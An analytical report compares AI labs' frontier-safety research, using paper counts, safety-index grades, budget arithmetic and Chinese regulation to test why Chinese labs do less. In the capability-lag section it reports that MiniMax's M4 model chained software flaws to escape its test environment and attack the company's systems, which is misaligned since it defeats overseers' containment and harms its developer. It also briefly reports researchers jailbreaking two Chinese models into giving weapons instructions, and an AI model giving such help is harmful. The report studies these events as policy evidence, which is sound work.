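The Future of Life Institute also counted research papers relevant to severe risks from AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI labs' safety practices, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to May 2026 and added missing companies. The list covers research on dangerous capabilities, what happens inside models and how people can supervise them. It leaves out model cards, so test results that a company publishes only at launch don't count.

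| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rich companies differ widely in how many safety papers they publish. Meta published about a fifth as many as Anthropic, and xAI published none. Google DeepMind's output fell from 2023 to 2025 while its parent grew richer, although it seems to have recovered in 2026.

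OpenAI's safety research continued after the superalignment team ended. The company published most of its safety papers after the dispute over the team's chips had begun, including 14 since the start of 2025. Paper counts are a rough guide to resources at best, since a paper can take two people a month or twenty people a year.

Alibaba has four papers in the count and the two start-ups have none, which is some evidence for the economic explanation within China. But four is very few for a company of Alibaba's size, and less than half of Meta's total. The institute may also have missed papers from Chinese companies, because the original list concentrated on Western labs. The count does not include Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu.

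### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index covers much more than papers, assessing nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas using public evidence and a survey. Seven outside reviewers graded the areas they knew best on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They used absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores. The table omits two of the six areas, governance and information sharing.

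| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | D− |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− |
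| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. Anthropic and xAI, both rich American companies, are two points apart, so something other than money must explain much of the differences.

xAI's place below Zhipu and Alibaba is less informative than it looks. It depends on the area for current harms, where reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. That is a serious failure, but mostly one of content safety. On risk assessment, the area closest to dangerous-capability testing, xAI got a D− and all three Chinese companies got an F. Every American company did better there than every Chinese one, as the economic explanation would predict.

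Two other features of the index could make the Chinese companies look worse than they are. It relies mainly on what companies publish, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The five companies that answered have the five highest scores, probably both because answering helps and because careful companies are more willing to answer. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the Future of Life Institute itself, by answering its survey and endorsing the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which it organised.

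The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before Zhipu published its tests of GLM-5.3, Tencent released its system card for Hy4 and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment. Zhipu and DeepSeek would probably get better grades for risk assessment now.

Changes in rank since the previous edition, in winter 2025, don't match changes in the labs' finances. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, though it had been highly profitable throughout. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the same six months that it raised $20 billion and joined SpaceX. It had answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one, which may explain part of the fall.

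No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. These trials, which compare people working with and without a model's help, are among the most expensive tests, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all have paid for one. None of the three scored above a C+ for risk assessment with the tests they did run, so a rich Chinese lab that copied their testing would still fall well short of what the reviewers wanted.

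### The same share of very different budgets

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. In the same six months Zhipu spent 1.595 billion yuan, or about $228 million. Suppose both had given 2% to frontier safety:

| | OpenAI | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $6,700 million | $228 million |
| Safety spending at 2% | $134 million | $4.6 million |

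OpenAI would have spent 29 times as much on safety, or $129 million more. More generally,

gap in safety spending = gap in research spending × gap in safety shares

If Zhipu had spent only 0.5% of its budget on safety, the gap in safety spending would have been about 118-fold. Budget size would account for a factor of 29, and the difference in safety's share for a factor of 4. Neither company publishes its safety spending, so the real gap is unknown, and only indirect measures can suggest how much of it comes from budget size.

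Budget size could account for the whole gap in papers. OpenAI published 28 from 2023 to May 2026, so a company with the same priorities and a twenty-ninth of its budget would have published about one. Zhipu published none, but a difference of one paper is too small to show that its priorities differ. DeepSeek also published none, which is no more surprising because it spent even less than Zhipu in 2025.

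That calculation may underestimate how many safety papers Zhipu should have published, because safety papers depend more on researchers' time than on chips, and most of OpenAI's extra spending probably went on chips. Zhipu had 657 research and development staff in June 2025. If OpenAI had five times as many and safety papers rose in proportion to staff, Zhipu should have published five or six, and a total of zero would be hard to explain by chance.

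Budget size explains much less of the gap in basic testing. Two per cent of Zhipu's research spending, about 64 million yuan a year, would pay for most of the illustrative safety programme, and a basic set of tests costs Zhipu about as much as it costs OpenAI. If both companies spent the same share on safety, Zhipu should have produced far fewer research papers than OpenAI but still had test results to publish with each flagship model. Zhipu's F for risk assessment in June suggests that it either spent a share well below 2% or ran tests it didn't publish.

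The second possibility has some support. Zhipu told the institute that before releasing its current frontier model, it had trained a version to be as good as possible at tasks linked to deception and autonomy, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had not done this for theirs. OpenAI argued that it didn't need to, because users can't retrain a model whose weights it keeps private. The institute could not check companies' answers, and Zhipu only ticked a box, without giving results. Zhipu's answer still suggests that the American labs' lead is larger in some kinds of test than in others.

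These figures don't show that well-funded Western labs as a group give safety a larger share. Anthropic probably gives it a larger share than most, OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly got 1–2% of the compute, and the shares at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known. A large safety research programme seems to need a lot of money, since no poorly funded lab in the index has one. But money is not enough, since Meta and xAI had it and did far less than Anthropic.

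Anthropic's early history suggests that a lab can start investing in safety before it is rich. Its annualized revenue grew from zero to about $100 million during 2023, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. That was close to what Zhipu earned in 2025, and both companies relied mainly on investors' money. In 2023 Anthropic published seven of the safety papers in the institute's count and the first version of its safety framework, in which it promised to pause development if its precautions fell behind its models. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, so they were unusually willing to pay for it. By 2026 the company was much richer, and it had replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends on how far ahead of its competitors it believes it is.

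## Other causes that would produce the same pattern

Money can't be the only factor, since Anthropic published safety research before it was rich and Tencent published little for years despite being rich. Chinese labs also face few regulatory requirements on severe risks, have mostly trailed the leading American models, and answer to a government that wants growth. Any of these could lead a lab to do little safety work even if it had ample money and chips.

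### What Chinese rules ask for

If labs do safety work because of regulation, rich and poor labs alike should do what the law requires and neglect the rest. Their behaviour should also change when the rules change, even if their finances don't. Under the economic explanation, richer labs should do more safety work than poorer ones.

Observers often say that no Chinese rule sets duties according to what a model can do. The table compares this claim with the main rules. The descriptions of those rules come from Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the AI agent testing paper *Boiling the Frog* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The last row comes from *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee, TC260, issued in September.

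| Rule | Status | What brings a developer under it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Binding | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| GB/T 45654-2025, which sets tests for such services | Recommended standard | Offering a generative AI service |
| Ethics review | Binding | Carrying out AI work of almost any kind |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding, but addressed to the state | Nothing directly; it tells the state to strengthen risk monitoring |
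| Security standard for AI agents | Mandatory once finished | Offering an AI agent application |
| Export controls on AI | Proposed | Exporting any of 23 listed technologies |
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing; it grades risks by use, intelligence and scale |

The common claim holds up. None of the binding rules has a threshold that a model crosses by becoming better at biology or hacking. The export proposal comes closest, since it would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict those that find software flaws, but a lab could avoid it by selling only in China. (The recommended standard is probably compulsory in practice. *Boiling the Frog* treats it as something that providers must satisfy.)

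Framework 3.0 does grade risk partly by a model's level of intelligence, and it calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick although it isn't mandatory. That gives companies some reason to follow it, but much less than a rule that could block a launch would.

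Courts add some pressure after harm has happened. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a new Supreme People's Court opinion makes the provider of a generative AI service liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. But a victim may struggle to prove that a lab was careless when no rule specifies which tests a careful lab would run.

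Evidence from the models also favours the regulatory explanation. Researchers at the China Media Project got weapons instructions from both DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Both companies, one a start-up and the other a giant, had to satisfy strict content rules, but their models failed in the same way. The test was informal, but it suggests that labs put their effort into what officials check. Those checks may not be thorough, either. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing of AI guardrails.

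The main evidence against the regulatory explanation is that Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 began to require large developers to publish and follow one. A lack of rules can explain why Chinese labs weren't forced to act, but it doesn't explain why none of them acted voluntarily as early as Anthropic did.

### Whether compliance uses up the safety budget

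Complying with Chinese rules could also take money and staff away from frontier-safety work. If so, the labs with the heaviest compliance burden should do the least frontier-safety work, and the amount should fall as the number of rules grows.

According to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, Zhipu warned investors about at least six sets of rules, covering content censorship, data security and military use. The article is weak evidence because it says the prospectus quantified this burden but gives no figures, and it puts Zhipu's staff at about 500, far below the 883 the company reported for June 2025.

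A rough estimate suggests that the burden is small for a lab of Zhipu's size. Testing a model on 70,000 questions, the top of the range reported for content filings, would take about 200 chip-hours at 5,000 tokens per question, or $400 of rented computing. One employee spending a minute on each answer would need about seven months to check them all. The filing also requires a long report and a review of the training data, and moderation is continuous. But even 20 full-time staff at Zhipu's average pay would cost 20 million yuan a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 research spending.

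Compliance could still draw managers' attention away from other safety work. Managers at a company that has just passed a government safety assessment may feel that they have dealt with safety, especially as the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. However, the timing is evidence against a strong effect, because Chinese labs published more frontier-safety work in autumn 2026, when their regulatory burden was growing. France's Mistral, which faces no Chinese content filing for its European business, scored lower on safety than any of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.

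### Capability lag

A lab that is months behind the leaders can reasonably expect them to discover new dangers first. If its model is weaker than one people have already used for months without disaster, an expensive biology study may look pointless. If this explanation is right, safety work will begin when a lab's models catch up, whatever its finances, starting in the areas where those models are strongest.

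Zhipu fits this explanation well, since it first delayed releasing a model's weights after a jump in hacking ability, and its reports covered hacking in much more detail than biology. DeepSeek's December policy explicitly follows the same logic, because its requirements depend on how a model compares with the best open and closed models.

Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that during training and testing, MiniMax's M4 model broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also chained software flaws to escape its closed test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax then strengthened its security, left some abilities out of the public version and said it would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions.

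In August, MiniMax described no safety work in its results, although it had raised nearly HK$16 billion in July. It was still short of chips in December, when it complained of "persistent compute constraints" in its announcement of M4 and said it had run several types of chip at their power limits. So the company restricted M4 for safety reasons while compute was still scarce, after the model had proved capable of causing harm. The July money may have helped, but M4's behaviour better explains the timing.

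The announcement also says that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation together take 30 to 40% of MiniMax's research and development compute. Most of that evaluation presumably measures ordinary ability, but a lab already testing its models on that scale could add a basic set of dangerous-capability questions at very little extra cost.

Capability lag can't explain the whole pattern. DeepSeek's R1 came so close to the leading American models that it shook financial markets in January 2025, yet DeepSeek released it without safety results. In the SemiAnalysis count, reasoning models were barely more likely than other models to have a published safety result. A lab can also trail the best closed models while leading the open ones, and then nobody else has tested what happens when a model that strong is free to download.

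### Official priorities, founders and trained people

Beijing tells companies to develop AI quickly and safely, but usually puts development first. TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" in a document about safety. Lee notes that the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An essay on AI risk by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, began with concerns about hostile propaganda and political stability. If official priorities matter most, rich and poor labs should change course together when the signals from Beijing change. They did so in autumn 2026, after Xi Jinping called in July for measures "to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. But Xi had already asked for risk monitoring and early-warning systems in April 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues,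 and the labs published little for more than a year afterwards, so a speech alone may not be enough to change what labs do.

If founders' beliefs affect safety spending, labs with similar budgets should spend different amounts on it. Martin Chorzempa tells Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both aim to build artificial general intelligence, so their founders almost certainly think powerful AI is possible, but they may expect it to arrive gradually. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine general intelligence emerging through robots and contact with the physical world, rather than through software that rapidly improves itself. Someone with that view would see less urgency in testing for a sudden loss of control, but would have just as much reason to test whether a model could help with biological weapons. Anthropic's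 founders are the best evidence that beliefs can matter, but the public record on Chinese founders is too thin to judge whether theirs do.

A shortage of specialists would limit safety work even at a rich lab that wanted to do it, and labs close to the existing experts should do better. Many of those experts work in universities and state-backed institutes. Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua University as the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and, as of mid-2025, did not test models itself. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, so it was better placed than most labs to find specialists, yet it had published no safety framework two years after promising one. DeepSeek got around the shortage by hiring Concordia AI.

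### How the causes combine

These causes can reinforce one another. A tight budget may reduce frontier-safety work only because nobody outside the lab insists on that work. A lab that is short of money still pays its electricity bill and files its content-safety report, but it cuts what it can do without.

Few customers insist on safety work. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports regulators' concern that companies may be taking on serious risks without knowing it when they adopt cheap Chinese tools or open-source software that relies on Chinese models. A company that doesn't know which model it is using can't ask the developer how it was tested. Voluntary promises have not made up for the lack of customer pressure. Zhang and colleagues count three Chinese companies, including MiniMax, among the 20 that eventually signed the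 Seoul commitments. None of the three had published the safety framework it promised.

A legal duty could raise safety spending where extra money doesn't, because it would make safety part of the minimum a lab must spend. Without a duty, the earlier formula for safety spending, a × (B − M), gives safety a fraction a of what remains of the budget B after the lab has paid the minimum M for a competitive model. For example, if a lab with Zhipu's 2025 research budget of 3,180 million yuan needed 3,000 million to stay competitive and gave safety 2% of the rest, it would spend 3.6 million yuan on safety.

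| Situation | Safety spending |
|---|---|
| No duty | 3.6 million yuan |
| No duty, but 1,000 million yuan of new money | 23.6 million yuan |
| A duty to run the 73-million-yuan programme, no new money | At least 73 million yuan |

Without the duty, the lab would need a budget of 6,650 million yuan, more than twice what it has, to spend 73 million on safety. The required minimum of 3,000 million is invented, but the result is similar whenever safety gets only a small share of what remains after that minimum.

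A duty to run the tests would also create a new problem for a lab short of money. If the lab's budget were 3,050 million yuan, it would have only 50 million left for a programme that costs 73 million, so it would have to fall behind its rivals, break the rule or comply only on paper. The pressure would ease somewhat if every competitor had to pay for the same tests, though Chinese labs would still worry about American competitors.

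The next table sorts the labs by how much money they have and by outside demand for frontier safety, meaning pressure from regulators, customers or investors. Several placements are judgement calls because nobody measures this demand and the start-ups' finances changed quickly.

| | Weak outside demand | Stronger outside demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight money** | Zhipu and MiniMax before their 2026 share sales, and probably StepFun: little published work | No clear case |
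| **Ample money** | The four giants until autumn 2026, and DeepSeek while High-Flyer paid: little published work | Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax since autumn 2026: more work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: much more. xAI: little beyond a written framework |

The left-hand column suggests that money makes little difference when outside demand is weak. The bottom row suggests, less clearly, that demand matters, because the Chinese labs' models became more capable as demand grew. xAI is an exception. It is rich and California law applies to it, but it has done little beyond writing the kind of document the law requires, and it drafted its first version before the law passed.

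The most informative case would be a lab with little money that faces strong demand for safety work. China has no such lab for frontier safety, but it has many for content safety. Small companies that offer public chatbots pay for the tests and paperwork because they can't launch without them. The comparison isn't perfect, since content tests need fewer specialists than a biology study does, but it shows that poor Chinese companies find money for safety work when the law makes it a condition of doing business.

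China could extend that condition to severe risks fairly easily. Compliance Week argues that regulators could add capability tests to the existing filing without a new legal theory. They would need standards for which models to review and what evidence a developer must submit. The tests would depend on what officials choose to measure. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a state-led benchmark would address problems such as data leaks and false answers. A lab could do well on both without testing whether its model would help someone work with a pathogen.

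A rule can also require developers to put resources into safety. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the European Union's code requires developers to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that are covered by the underlying law and don't sign must show in another way that they comply with it. The word "appropriate" is vague enough that a reluctant company might still do very little.

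China has announced no timetable for its planned AI safety rules, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). If the rules require dangerous-capability tests, StepFun and similar labs will provide the missing case, in which a lab must test without a large cash reserve. If they start testing soon after the rules take effect, without raising new money, the lack of a requirement will have held back testing more than the lack of funds did.
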